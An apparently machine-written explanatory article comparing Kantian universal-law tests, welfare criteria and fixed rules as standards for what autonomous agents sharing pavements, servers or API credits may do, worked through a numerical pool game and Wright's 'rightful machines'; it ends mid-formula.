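# Criteria for permissible action among autonomous agents that share resources: universal-law tests, welfare and fixed rules

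## Shared resources and the question of what an agent may do

A permission criterion is a standard that sorts an agent's possible actions into permitted and forbidden ones. Autonomous agents need one when they share a road, a server, a budget or a fishery, because what one takes affects what the others can get. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have developed three broad kinds. Universal-law tests, which go back to Immanuel Kant, permit an action only if it could hold as a law for every agent. Welfare criteria rank outcomes by some combination of the agents' payoffs, such as their sum or the smallest of them, and favour actions that lead to high-ranked outcomes. Fixed rule systems specify in advance what is permitted and forbidden, and agents follow them without recalculating the effects each time.

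*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) uses a definition from research on multi-agent systems, in which an agent is a computational process that receives observations from an environment and selects actions under a standing objective. Without the word "computational", the definition also covers people and companies.

### Two shared resources

Delivery robots sharing a pavement are a simple case. In July 2026 the transport department of Washington, D.C., announced that Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics would join Robot.com on the city's pavements (*District Department of Transportation Issues Two Additional Permits for Personal Delivery Devices*, 2026). For its first three months, each operator may run at most 25 robots, in zones of up to one square mile. The robots belong to rival firms and have their own deliveries to make. Loke (2021) predicted in *Designed to Cooperate* that such robots would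 compete for walkway space with people and with one another. Camron Bridgford, who worked on a pilot programme in four American cities, told the magazine Next City about two robots that stood face to face outside a Miami restaurant, blocking each other, until one backed out (*Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*).

Software agents share less visible resources, including computational resources, budgets, tools, memory and API capacity (Samoylenko, *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems*). An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program requests work from another, and providers usually limit or charge for the requests. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe an organisation that gives a team of agents a fixed pool of API credits each day. Any one agent gets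 further with its own task by calling the service freely, but together the agents use up the credits long before the daily reset. Every task then stalls, including those of agents that made few calls.

Pavement and credits are both shared resources because several agents can draw on them, and one agent's use leaves less or worse for the others. Economists call such goods rival. They often add a second condition, that nobody can easily keep users out, and *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) defines a common-pool resource by both conditions. The second holds fairly well for a pavement but badly for an API, whose provider can cut off an account at once. Whether users can be kept out affects how one might enforce a limit much more than what the limit should be.

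### Permission, procedure and enforcement

An action is permitted if the criterion allows it and forbidden if the criterion rules it out. It is required if every alternative open to the agent is forbidden. The D.C. Council's *Personal Delivery Device Act of 2018* has examples of each. A permit holder "may operate" robots on pavements and crossings but does not have to. A robot may not carry hazardous materials. It "shall yield the right-of-way to traffic", which in the Act includes pedestrians, cyclists and animals as well as cars.

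Criteria differ in how much choice they leave an agent. A limit of two units still allows an agent to take one unit or none. A criterion that permits only the best available action leaves a choice only when several actions tie for best.

A criterion determines which actions are permitted. A procedure is how an agent works out, in the middle of a delivery, whether a given action is among them, and enforcement is what makes the agent comply. The D.C. law separates the three quite well, though discussions of machine conduct often conflate them. Its criterion includes the duty to yield. It leaves the procedure to the companies, whose robots must be able to operate both with and without a human operator's direct control. For enforcement, the head of the transport department may suspend or revoke a permit, and the city can impose fines. A city can also change one part without changing the others.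 West Hollywood's first agreement with robot operators, in 2020, had no "sticks", a city planner told Next City, and the new contract adds penalties for breaking accessibility rules and for leaving the permitted zone.

The separation also helps in judging objections. A robot that cannot predict how much delay it will cause to everyone in the street cannot use total welfare as its procedure, but the city could still use total welfare as its criterion when it decides which simple rules to give the robot. The complaint that selfish agents will ignore a standard is about enforcement, and it applies to any standard that asks an agent to give something up. Loke proposes that each machine should ask what action it would want all of them to take, which is both a criterion and a procedure. Loke also proposes that cities should certify robots as "pro-social and cooperative" before letting them onto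 the street, which is enforcement.

### The pool example

A small numerical example makes it possible to compare criteria exactly. Three agents draw x₁, x₂ and x₃ units from a pool of 12. Write X for the total draw, x₁ + x₂ + x₃. Agent i's yield is

xᵢ × (12 − X).

The units could be jobs running on a shared server, with 12 − X as the speed of each job, so every added job slows down all the others. The yield is the agent's payoff, a number that measures how well an outcome serves that agent's own objective. The lecture notes *Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes* analyse this standard example for any number of agents and a resource of size 1, and another set, *A Whirlwind Tour of Game Theory*, presents it as players sharing bandwidth.

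In the first case, there is no criterion and each agent does the best it can for itself. If the other two draw t units between them, an agent that draws x gets x(12 − t − x). The derivative with respect to x is 12 − t − 2x, which is zero when x = (12 − t)/2, so the agent's best draw is half of what the others leave.

All three agents can follow that formula only if each draws 3, because the other two then take 6 and leave 6, and half of 6 is 3. The total draw is 9, each unit is worth 12 − 9 = 3, and each agent gets 3 × 3 = 9. If one agent alone switched to 2, it would get 2 × 4 = 8, and if it switched to 4, it would get 4 × 2 = 8, so neither change would help. When no agent can gain by changing only its own action, the set of actions is called a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash.

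If each agent draws 2, the total is 6, each unit is worth 6, and each agent gets 12. All three are better off than in the equilibrium, but the arrangement is not stable. When two agents draw 2 each, they leave 8 for the third, whose best draw is 4. The total then rises to 8 and the worth of a unit falls to 4, so the third agent gets 16 and the other two get 8 each.

| Draws | Worth of each unit | Yields | Sum of yields |
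|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 (Nash equilibrium) | 3 | 9, 9, 9 | 27 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 12, 12, 12 | 36 |
| 2, 2, 4 | 4 | 8, 8, 16 | 32 |

This arrangement is not stable either, because an agent drawing 2 while the others draw 2 and 4 can raise its yield from 8 to 9 by drawing 3. The total draw then returns to 9 and the sum of the yields to 27.

This pattern is usually called the tragedy of the commons, after Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), an essay mainly about human population growth. Hardin took the scenario from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. In it, herdsmen share an open pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, which Hardin scores as nearly +1. The damage from overgrazing falls on everyone, so his share is only a fraction of −1, and he and every other herdsman therefore add animals.

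The pool has the same structure, with actual values for the fractions. If three agents each draw 2 units and one of them then draws another, the new unit is worth 5, but it lowers the value of each of the six units already in use by 1. The agent bears 2 of that loss of 6, and the others bear 4. The agent therefore gains 5 − 2 = 3, while the group as a whole loses 1.

Hardin's herdsmen go on adding cattle until the pasture is ruined, but the agents in the pool stop at 3 units each, because the more units an agent holds, the more of the damage falls on itself. Their loss is moderate, since they get 27 of a possible 36. The loss grows with the number of agents. In general n agents draw 12/(n + 1) units each, so eleven agents would draw 1 each and get 11 in total from a pool that could still give them 36. Complete ruin can also be an equilibrium if yields never fall below zero, as *Nash Equilibria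 and Pareto Efficient Outcomes* assumes. When each of three agents tries to draw 6, any two of them already claim the whole pool, so no agent can get anything by cutting back alone. The baseline in what follows is the equilibrium at 3.

The example leaves out time. A stretch of pavement is free again as soon as the robot has gone, but the number of fish in a fishery next year depends on how many remain this year. Perolat and colleagues distinguish the stock of a renewable resource from the flow it supplies. Taking too much of the flow shrinks the stock, which reduces every later flow. For such resources, the figures for a single round understate the harm from overuse.

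Overuse is not inevitable. Perolat and colleagues note that human communities often organise themselves to manage a common resource, and Reid and colleagues list conditions under which commons survive: monitoring, enforceable quotas, and sanctions that grow with the offence. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", with taxes and parking fines as examples. This remedy addresses enforcement but leaves open what the herdsmen should agree on. A permission criterion must specify that, in particular how many cattle each of them may keep.

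### Waste and fairness

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change could make one agent better off without making another worse off. The equilibrium of the pool is not efficient, since moving from three draws of 3 to three draws of 2 raises everybody's yield. The outcome with draws of 2, 2 and 4 is not efficient either. Shrinking all three draws by a quarter, to 1.5, 1.5 and 3, raises the yields from 8, 8 and 16 to 9, 9 and 18, so even the agent with the largest draw benefits. Scaling the draws to a total of 6 also raises every agent's yield from any other total that leaves something to share, so the efficient outcomes are exactly those in which the draws total 6.

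Efficiency does not depend on who draws the 6 units. If one agent takes all six and the others take none, the yields are 36, 0 and 0, which is as efficient as 12 each. Choosing between these outcomes requires a further standard. Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, describe two common ones, the utilitarian, which looks at the sum of the payoffs or costs, and the egalitarian, which looks at the worst-off agent. They point out that such numerical standards suit payoffs with a concrete meaning, such as money or delay. Where a payoff only records which outcomes an agent prefers, Pareto efficiency is safer because it does not require adding one agent's payoff to another's. The yields in the pool are amounts of a single good, so one can add them.

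### What a good criterion should do

A criterion should first determine whether an action is permitted. The D.C. Act gives a delivery robot the same rights-of-way as a pedestrian, except that the robot must yield to traffic, and the Act's list of what counts as traffic does not mention other delivery robots. The Act therefore has no explicit rule for two robots that meet on a narrow pavement. Adding a rule that each robot must give way to the other would not help much, since both would then wait.

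The agent, or whoever designs it, must also be able to work out the verdict with the information and time available. This is difficult because the same action can be harmless at one moment and harmful at the next. As Hardin wrote, "the morality of an act is a function of the state of the system". A draw of 4 from an otherwise idle pool yields 32 and hurts no one. When two other agents are drawing 2 each, the same draw leaves each of them with a third less than if the third agent had also drawn 2. To apply a criterion that accounts for this difference, an agent needs to know what the others are doing, and a delivery robot or a program calling an API often does not. An agent can apply a flat limit without this knowledge, but the limit will sometimes forbid a harmless act.

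Fairness and the avoidance of waste are separate demands, since the division into 36, 0 and 0 wastes nothing but is unfair. Waste can come from too much restraint as well as too little. If a cautious rule limited every agent to a draw of 1, each unit would be worth 9 and each agent would get 9, which is no better than the equilibrium the rule was meant to prevent.

Finally, a criterion has to work under partial compliance, when some agents follow it and others do not. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint fails among organisations that share a resource, because a company that configures its agents to hold back soon loses out to companies that do not. They infer this from incentives and do not measure it, but the pool example supports it as far as a single round can. If two agents keep to a draw of 2 while the third draws 4, those two end up with 8 each. They would have had 9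 each if all three had ignored the criterion and settled at the equilibrium.

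## Kant's principle of right and everyone's freedom

Immanuel Kant published the *Doctrine of Right* (*The Science of Right* in an older English translation) in 1797 as the first half of *The Metaphysics of Morals*. "Right" translates the German *Recht*, which covers law, justice and entitlement. Kant defines right as the whole set of conditions under which one person's choices can fit together with everyone else's under a universal law.

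The coexistence test follows from this definition (6:230, meaning volume 6, page 230 of the standard German edition). It permits whatever "can coexist with everyone's freedom in accordance with a universal law", in the translation used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*. Kant adds that anyone who hinders such an action wrongs the person doing it. A permission under this test therefore includes a duty on others not to interfere, as well as the absence of a prohibition.

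### Freedom as independence

Kant defines freedom as independence from being constrained by another person's choice (6:237). A flat battery or a steep hill limits what someone can do, but it does not subject them to another person's choice. Freedom in this sense differs from free will, the ability to choose in a world governed by natural laws. Kant calls this independence the only right people have by birth. It includes equality, since no one may bind others to more than those others could bind them to in return.

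Kant limits right in three ways. It covers only actions that can affect other people. It protects people's choices but not their mere wishes, so an unkind refusal to help does not violate it. It also ignores people's purposes. Whether a merchant's purchase is rightful depends on whether both sides agreed freely, not on the merchant's profit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the condition about affecting others is vague, because almost any action has some distant effect on somebody.

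Motives do not matter either. According to Kant, I can be indifferent to your freedom, or even wish to violate it, and still act rightly as long as my outward action leaves it intact. Ethics also requires people to respect the freedom of others because it is right to do so. The coexistence test thus suits machines better than much of moral philosophy does, since we can judge where a delivery robot drives without knowing whether it has motives.

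### Why right includes coercion

Kant argues at 6:231 that a right always carries an authority to coerce those who violate it. Whatever resists an obstacle to an effect helps to bring that effect about, and a wrong is an obstacle to freedom under universal laws. Coercion that resists the wrong is therefore a "hindering of a hindrance", and it is consistent with the freedom that the wrong would have hindered. In Kant's example, a creditor's right to payment means that he may have the debtor forced to pay, not that he may appeal to the debtor's conscience.

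Criterion and enforcement are thus much closer in Kant than in the D.C. robot law, where the city can change one and keep the other. But Kant does separate them in the case of a shipwrecked man who pushes another off a plank to save himself. No penalty could deter the man, because a death sentence that may come later frightens him less than drowning. Kant concludes that the act is unlawful but exempt from punishment.

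The argument also justifies only as much force as it takes to remove the obstacle. If an agent exceeds its share of a server, reducing its use to that share removes the obstacle. Banning its owner for a year would need further justification.

### The dispute over the categorical imperative

The categorical imperative is Kant's supreme principle of morality, and the maxim test is its best-known formula. Scholars disagree about whether the coexistence test derives from the categorical imperative. Allen Wood and Marcus Willaschek argue that the Doctrine of Right is independent of it. Kant's remark that the law of right is "a postulate which is not capable of further proof" seems to support them.

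Guyer, in *The Moral Foundation of Right*, defends the opposite view, that right is the part of morality that others may enforce. Kant recognises only one categorical imperative and traces all obligation to it. Guyer thinks that the view he rejects rests on a mistake about motives. The imperative requires only that people act on principles that could be universal laws, or that they treat humanity as an end. Acting out of respect for the moral law earns what Kant calls moral worth, but this goes beyond what the imperative requires. If the imperative did require that motive, right could not come from it, because people may comply with right out of fear of punishment. Arthur Ripstein takes a position between the two. He holds that right extends the categorical imperative to beings who occupy space and can get in each other's way, but does not follow from it alone.

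Guyer's point about motives is convincing, but it only removes an objection to the derivation and doesn't provide the derivation itself. The essay collection *Law and Morality in Kant* still treats the relationship between law and morality as an open question. The answer makes little difference to a permission criterion, since both sides accept that outward compliance is enough. The criterion depends more on which actions can "coexist" with everyone's freedom, and "coexist" can be understood in two quite different ways.

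### Coexistence as joint performance

On one reading, actions coexist if everyone can perform them together. The political philosopher Hillel Steiner has developed this idea into a theory of rights. He calls a set of rights compossible if no one's exercise of their rights makes it impossible for someone else to exercise theirs. For example, two people cannot both have a right to stand on the same square metre at noon.

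In the pool example, suppose the law is "each agent may draw up to 5 units". If all three agents draw the full amount, they need 15 units, but the pool has only 12. The law fails this requirement, even if the agents draw less on most days, because it grants permissions that they could not all use in full.

The law "up to 4 each" passes, since all three agents can draw 4 units at once, for a total of exactly 12. But each unit is then worth 12 − 12 = 0, so every agent gets 4 × 0 = 0.

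The result is the same with more agents. With n agents, the highest equal limit that passes is 12/n, and at that limit the yield is zero. Total yield is highest at half that limit, 6/n. The joint performance test also permits the Nash equilibrium, the ordinary tragedy of the commons, in which each agent draws 12/(n + 1), because those draws add up to less than 12.

Strengthening the test to require the greatest freedom that everyone can have equally makes matters worse if freedom is measured by how many units an agent may draw, because the test then selects the limit of 4 over the limit of 2. Checking whether all the actions can be performed together is still useful, although it does not test for waste. For example, if a provider promises 5 units to each of three customers, adding up the promises is enough to show that it cannot keep them all.

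### Coexistence as independence

Ripstein's reading starts from Kant's definition of freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ripstein gives priority to being one's own master, a relation between people in which nobody dominates anybody else. On this reading, an action is wrong if it subjects one person to another's choice, even if both people could perform their actions together.

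This seems at first to give a better result in the pool. When two agents draw 2 units each and the third raises its draw from 2 to 4, the yields of the first two fall from 12 to 8. The third agent's choice has determined how much they get, so it may seem that the third agent has wronged them.

Kant's theory does not support that conclusion. A yield is like the merchant's profit, which the principle of right does not take into account. Someone who opens a second bakery in a street may halve the first baker's income without taking anything that belongs to him. Kant says people may do to one another whatever does not "take away anything that is theirs". The third agent has wronged the others only if the units it drew, or the speed at which the pool serves them, were already theirs.

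Some wrongs do not depend on property in this way. If someone snatches an apple out of my hand, he wrongs me whoever owns the apple, because he interferes with my body. The closest equivalent on a server would be deleting another agent's job while it is running. But whether an agent wrongs others by adding a job that slows theirs depends on how much of the server each agent is entitled to use.

### Property and public authority

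Kant therefore needs to explain how anything outside a person's body can belong to that person. He reasons that people can use things as means to their ends, and that a rule putting a usable thing beyond everyone's rightful use would restrict freedom without protecting anyone's. So it must be possible to own a thing without holding it, as an apple on a tree can belong to an owner who is away from home.

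Ownership places a duty on everyone else. If I declare that 4 units of the pool are mine, I claim to forbid all the others to use them, and as their equal I have no authority to do that. For Kant, property is a relation between the wills of several people, so one person's work on a thing cannot establish it. He therefore rejects John Locke's view that a person acquires a thing by mixing his labour with it. Only a will that includes everyone can impose the duty that comes with ownership, and this requires public institutions that make laws, judge disputes and enforce the judgments. People who cannot avoid affecting one another must therefore leave what Kant calls the state of nature and enter a civil condition.

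Kenneth Westphal objects that this argument establishes a right to use things but not a right to own them. The weaker conclusion is enough for the pool, because the agents need only a quota.

Claims that people make before a public authority exists are provisional. Kant explains them by a "permissive law", which scholars interpret differently. Reinhard Brandt takes it to permit temporarily what is really forbidden, while Joachim Hruschka takes it to grant legal powers over actions that were neither required nor forbidden. Brecher, in *Kant on Permissive Law*, argues that it is a prohibition that itself states the conditions under which the act is allowed. On this reading, claiming part of an unowned resource would be wrong in general but genuinely permitted under certain conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of provisional property, the claimant must act in anticipation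 of a civil condition and in conformity with it.

Once a law gives each agent in the pool a quota of 2, an agent that draws 4 wrongs the other two because it exceeds its quota. The draw also lowers their yields from 12 to 8, but that loss is not what wrongs them. If the law had set the quota at 4, the same draw would have lowered their yields just as much without wronging anyone.

### Wright's rightful machines

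In *Rightful Machines* (2022), Ava Thomas Wright, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, applies this theory to autonomous machines. The paper begins with the Moral Machine Experiment, in which millions of people decided online whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Most wanted to spare the larger number. They also tended to spare people of higher status over those of lower status, and fit people over overweight people. Wright argues that a car programmed with such preferences would fail to respect people as equals, however many people shared them.

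Wright proposes that designers should begin with duties of right, which others may enforce, and only then turn to duties of virtue, such as the duty to help others. One reason is that a law requiring drivers to give assistance at the scene of an accident is more precise, and so easier to program, than a general duty of kindness. Another is that duties of right demand only outward conformity, which a machine can achieve without being capable of moral choice. If machines did become capable of it, forcing them to be virtuous would violate their freedom, but holding them to duties of right might not. Wright also fears machines that manage people's lives to serve somebody's contested ideals.

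The claim about precision is only partly convincing. Some legal duties are exact, but "drive with reasonable care" requires a lot of judgment, and it is one of the duties a self-driving car most needs to follow.

On Kant's view, duties of right take priority over private ethical judgment because even perfectly ethical people would disagree about their rights, and none of them has the authority to decide for the rest. Wright uses this to explain two versions of the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In one version, someone could save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. The law already gives the man a right not to die in order to help others, so pushing him is not permitted. In the other version, the trolley's driver must either hit five people or turn onto a track where there is one. The driver has a legal duty not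 to kill the one and a legal duty to drive safely, which protects the five. The priority of right cannot settle this case, because both duties are duties of right.

Kant denied that duties could conflict. Wright thinks this is false of actual law. For example, one traffic law might require drivers to stop at stop signs while another forbids stopping in front of military bases. If an official puts up a stop sign in front of a base without considering either law, drivers there are required both to stop and not to stop. Wright therefore treats consistency as a requirement that the law must meet. Nobody could consent to obey two contradictory duties, so enforcing either would be arbitrary, and a public authority has to revise or qualify one of them.

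Within limits, it does not matter which way the authority decides. Wright's conference paper *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* illustrates this with a self-driving car that cannot brake in time for five people crossing a motorway, which is generally illegal. Swerving would kill a motorcyclist in the next lane. Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays for deaths whoever was at fault, and one death costs less than five, so it will program the car to swerve. Under contributory negligence, people who were at fault cannot recover damages, so the manufacturer owes nothing for the five and will program the car to go straight. The paper holds that each rule is rightfully enforceable where it is the law.

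The example shows that different legal systems can resolve the same conflict differently, but it illustrates a rightful machine less well. Both rules determine who pays after a death, and neither imposes a duty to steer in one direction. The manufacturer is minimising its costs rather than working out its duty.

### A logic for conflicting duties

A machine that follows the law needs some way to reason when two duties conflict. Standard deontic logic, the usual formal logic of obligation, cannot describe conflicts like the one at the base's stop sign, because one of its axioms rules out an act being both obligatory and forbidden. Without that axiom, the logic would combine the driver's duty to stop and duty not to stop into a single duty to do both. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, and in deontic logic a duty extends to whatever it implies. The driver would therefore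 have a duty to do anything, including driving through the gate.

Logicians have weakened various rules to block this result. Wright, in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, objects that the contradictions then remain "like icebergs around which reasoning proceeds gingerly". The law needs a decision between the two sides of each contradiction. Wright turns to non-monotonic logic, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. For example, someone who hears that Chilly is a bird concludes that Chilly flies, but withdraws the conclusion on learning that Chilly is a penguin.

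Such a logic divides conflicting rules into internally consistent sets. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what all the sets have in common. At the base, such a reasoner accepts that there is a stop sign and a base, but reaches no verdict on stopping. A credulous reasoner selects one set and acts on it. Wright chooses credulous reasoning because Kant's theory requires that the law settle what people's duties are.

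Wright implements this with answer set programming, in which software lists every set of conclusions that the rules and facts consistently support. In one example, a minor has killed someone, and one law requires that killers be punished while another forbids punishing minors. The program finds three sets: one in which the killer is punished and the rule about minors is set aside, one in which the killer is not punished and the rule about killers is set aside, and one in which both rules are set aside and there is no verdict. An extra line in the program requires a verdict, which eliminates the third set and leaves two that each record which rule was set aside.

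The program does not choose between the two remaining answers. In another example, a shooting in self-defence falls under both a ban on murder and a permission to use force. Wright resolves the conflict by writing the exception for self-defence into the ban, which leaves a single answer. Criminal law established that exception long ago, so the programmer only had to copy it. Kant wanted permissions to take this form, with their conditions inside the prohibition and not in a separate list of exceptions.

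In the 2022 chapter, Wright leaned towards belief revision logics, which rewrite the rules when they conflict. Wright worried that a non-monotonic logic might leave conflicting rules in place indefinitely and hide the choice between them in a ranking. The later programs partly address this worry by recording every qualification.

Wright does not address a further difficulty that arises when there are many agents. If two cars approach the base and each selects its own consistent set, the first may stop and the second may drive into the back of it. Each car has reasoned consistently, but their actions do not coexist. The cars need the same answer, so it has to come from outside them. This is Kant's own argument for a public authority, and it is especially strong for machines that must act before any court can meet.

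### Indeterminacy, silence and the freedom of machines

The most common objection to the coexistence test is that it is indeterminate. In the pool, limits of 1, 2, 3 or 4 units each all have the form of a universal law, and so does a lottery for the units. Kant largely concedes this, holding that reason alone cannot specify people's rights in every case. He instead restricts the authority that specifies them to laws that a whole people could possibly consent to. This rules out a law that gives one class hereditary privileges, because people outside the class would have no reason to agree to it, but allows a fairly distributed war tax even if most people oppose the war.

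This restriction would exclude a rule that gives one company's agents permanent priority in the pool. It helps much less in choosing between a limit of 2 and a limit of 4, because both distribute the units equally. To prefer 2, the authority has to compare the yields, but Kant denies that the happiness of citizens can be the basis of the state. His main reason is that a government should not impose its own idea of happiness on people. A limit of 2 need not do that, because it leaves each agent with more to use for whatever purpose it has. Still, the reason for choosing 2 comes from concern for welfare rather than from the coexistence test.

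The test also gives no answer when no statute or precedent covers a conflict between duties. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* concludes that neither duty is then enforceable and that, legally, one may resolve the conflict however one likes. The 2022 chapter suggests minimising rights violations as a fallback, but also doubts whether justice allows anyone to violate one person's rights to protect five others. A small-scale example is two delivery robots that meet on a narrow pavement with no rule about which should back up. Kant holds that people in such a situation have a duty to establish a common authority. Here that duty falls on the robots' operators and the city, but it does not resolve a standoff already under way.

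How much this gap matters depends on who owns the resource. An organisation that gives its own agents a pool of API credits can divide the credits as it likes, because contract and property law give it control over them. The gap matters much more on a public pavement, or wherever agents from different countries use something that no single legal system governs.

Wright holds that a law that violates fundamental rights imposes no duty to obey, and that a rightful machine acts only on legitimate laws. Somebody must therefore make a moral judgment about a law before the machine can follow it. This brings back some of the controversy that focusing on right instead of virtue was supposed to avoid, though perhaps only in extreme cases.

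Finally, it is unclear whose freedom counts when the agents are machines. Kant attributes the right to freedom to every person "in virtue of his humanity", and Wright's machines must respect the rights of "real human persons". On this view, the freedom of pedestrians and of the people a delivery robot works for counts, but the robot has no freedom of its own that others' actions must coexist with.

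Suppose one firm runs two of the three agents in the pool and another runs the third. A limit of 2 per agent treats the agents equally, but it gives the first firm 4 × 6 = 24 and the second 12. A limit of 3 per firm keeps the total draw at 6 and gives each firm 18. Under the limit per agent, a firm can also gain by adding agents. If the second firm adds one, the total draw rises to 8 and each firm gets 4 × 4 = 16. The second firm gains 4, but the sum of the yields falls from 36 to 32. The limit of 25 robots in Washington applies to each operator, which avoids this problem as long as one company cannot register as several.

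## The universal-law test applied to an agent's policy

The coexistence test applies only to outward actions, whereas Kant's Formula of Universal Law, from the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), applies to the policy behind an action, including its purpose. Kant calls this policy a maxim, and the formula requires people to act only on a maxim that they "can at the same time will" as a universal law. If two agents draw the same amount from the same server for different purposes, the formula can therefore permit one agent's action and forbid the other's.

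### The steps of the test

*Kant's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the full form of a maxim as "I will do A in circumstances C in order to achieve E". Following Onora O'Neill and John Rawls, it describes the maxim test as having four steps. The agent first states its maxim, then imagines a world in which everyone acts on that maxim as if by a law of nature. Next, the agent checks whether it can conceive of acting on the maxim in that world. If so, the agent checks whether it could rationally will to act on the maxim there. The maxim is permissible only if it passes both checks.

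In Kant's best-known example, a man who needs money considers borrowing it by promising to repay it, though he knows he cannot. If everyone in need made such promises, nobody would believe them, so his own promise could not get him the money. This is a contradiction in conception, since he cannot coherently imagine his maxim as a law.

Other maxims fail only at the last step. People could live in a world where nobody helps anybody, but Kant argues that no one could rationally will such a world, because everyone has ends that depend on others' help. This is a contradiction in the will. The encyclopedia reconstructs Kant's argument against neglecting one's talents in the same way. Everyone wills their own happiness, and happiness depends on things like pianos and good meals, which exist only because some people developed their talents. Anyone who wills an end also wills the necessary means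 to it, so nobody can will a world without developed talents.

A contradiction in conception creates a perfect duty, which forbids acting on the maxim even once. A contradiction in the will creates an imperfect duty, which requires an agent to do something sometimes and to some extent. A delivery robot with an imperfect duty to help stranded robots could drive past any particular one, but it could not have a policy of always driving past.

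### What counts as a contradiction

John Stuart Mill objected that Kant never finds a real contradiction in universal immorality and shows only that it would have consequences nobody would choose. In *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, Korsgaard (1985) distinguishes three readings of the contradiction, each of which offers an answer to Mill. On the logical reading, the action becomes inconceivable once everyone does it. On the teleological reading, the universal law conflicts with a natural purpose or with a harmonious system of such purposes. On the practical reading, the action stops working as a means to the agent's own purpose once everyone uses it that way.

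The logical reading works well for the false promise. Promising is a practice that exists only because people generally follow its rules, so it would disappear if everyone in need of money broke them. Killing does not depend on any practice. Korsgaard discusses a case from the philosopher Paul Dietrichson, in which a woman plans to kill any baby of hers that weighs less than six pounds. Because this plan gives no reason for the killing, Korsgaard says it is not yet a proper maxim and changes it to killing babies who cry more than average in order to get enough sleep. A world in which all mothers did this would be horrible but conceivable.

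Dietrichson concluded that the maxim must involve a contradiction in the will. Korsgaard replies that this would produce the wrong kind of duty. The duty not to kill a child is strict, and others may enforce it, whereas a contradiction in the will produces duties that leave people some latitude.

The practical reading can forbid the killing as a contradiction in conception. If all mothers killed noisy babies, the woman's own mother might have killed her, and she has to be alive to get the sleep she wants. This argument is rather strained, since a woman who had been a quiet baby could reply that the law would have spared her. The same kind of argument works better against killing a rival to get a job, because under the universal law the next applicant would kill the winner.

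The teleological reading depends on knowing what things are naturally for. Kant, for example, argues that suicide from self-love is wrong because the purpose of self-love is to further life. A server has a purpose because somebody built it for one, but whoever states that purpose can largely determine whether a policy passes the test.

Scholars still disagree about which reading is right. Korsgaard defends the practical one mainly on philosophical grounds and accepts that Kant's wording supports all three. Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, argues that the logical reading is more faithful to the text and that Korsgaard misunderstands the role of purposes in Kant. Pauline Kleingeld instead locates the contradiction in trying to will a maxim as one's own and, at the same time, to will it as a universal law. She develops this view further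 in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation* (2023).

For agents that share a resource, the logical reading gives the same wasteful limit of 4 units each as the coexistence test, which asks whether everyone can perform the action together. This is because drawing units from a pool, like killing and unlike promising, does not depend on a convention. The practical reading gives different results.

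### The practical reading in the pool

We apply the practical reading to the pool by supposing that all three agents make the same draw and checking whether each achieves its purpose.

| Maxim | Yield to each if all act on it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Draw 3 to get some yield | 9 | Permitted |
| Draw 3 to get more than 12 | 9 | Forbidden |
| Draw 4 to get some yield | 0 | Forbidden |
| Draw 2 to get at least 12 | 12 | Permitted |

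Drawing 3 to get more than 12 can succeed in practice. If the other two agents draw 2 each, an agent that draws 3 gets 3 × 5 = 15. The test forbids this policy because it succeeds only when the others hold back. The test also forbids drawing 4, which joint performance allows.

An agent that draws 3 merely to get some yield passes the test, although its draw has the same effect on the others, whose yields fall from 12 to 10 in both cases. Anyone watching the pool could not tell which draw was permitted. The test therefore requires information about purposes that the operator of a shared server usually doesn't have, and a firm could often pass by stating a modest purpose.

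The maxim test differs from asking "what if everyone did that?" in the usual sense. If everyone drew 3, each agent would get 9 instead of the 12 it would get if everyone drew 2, and many people would conclude that nobody should draw 3. They would reach that conclusion by comparing outcomes. Mill thought Kant was really doing the same, but Korsgaard rejects that interpretation. Defining a rational being as one that opposes bad outcomes could produce a contradiction, but Kant is trying to show that rationality leads to morality, so he cannot include moral concern in the definition of rationality.

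The test also differs from the Golden Rule, under which people should treat others as they would want others to treat them. What the Golden Rule permits depends on what the agent wants. Under the Golden Rule, an operator who doesn't mind other robots cutting in front of its own could let its robots cut in too. Cutting in to arrive sooner fails the maxim test whatever the operator wants, because robots would not arrive sooner if they all cut in on one another.

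### Early attempts to program the test

The test has attracted computer scientists because it is formal and seems to need no list of approved actions. Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considers three ways to program it. The simplest has a machine deduce its actions directly from facts and check them for consistency. The second uses commonsense reasoning with non-monotonic logic, which Wright also uses to handle conflicting laws. The third resembles belief revision and aims at coherence.

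*Deontological Machine Ethics* warns that a bare consistency check may be vacuous, because it might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. Kant avoids this by adding premises, such as his claim about the purpose of self-love. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, reports that Powers doubts a machine could easily handle such premises, because they hold in general but have exceptions. For example, suicide out of self-love may be wrong even if giving up one's life to save one's family is not.

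*Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) proposes a version called the generalization principle. It applies to an "action plan", which is an action together with the agent's reasons for it. In the paper's example, I see watches on open display in a shop, I would like one, and I can get away with stealing one, so I steal one. If everyone with these reasons did the same, the shop would lock up its watches and install cameras. I could then no longer get away with it, so one of my reasons would no longer hold.

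Hooker and Kim express the principle in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. Write C(a) for "the reasons apply to agent a" and A(a) for "agent a performs the action". The plan is ethical only if

◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)) ).

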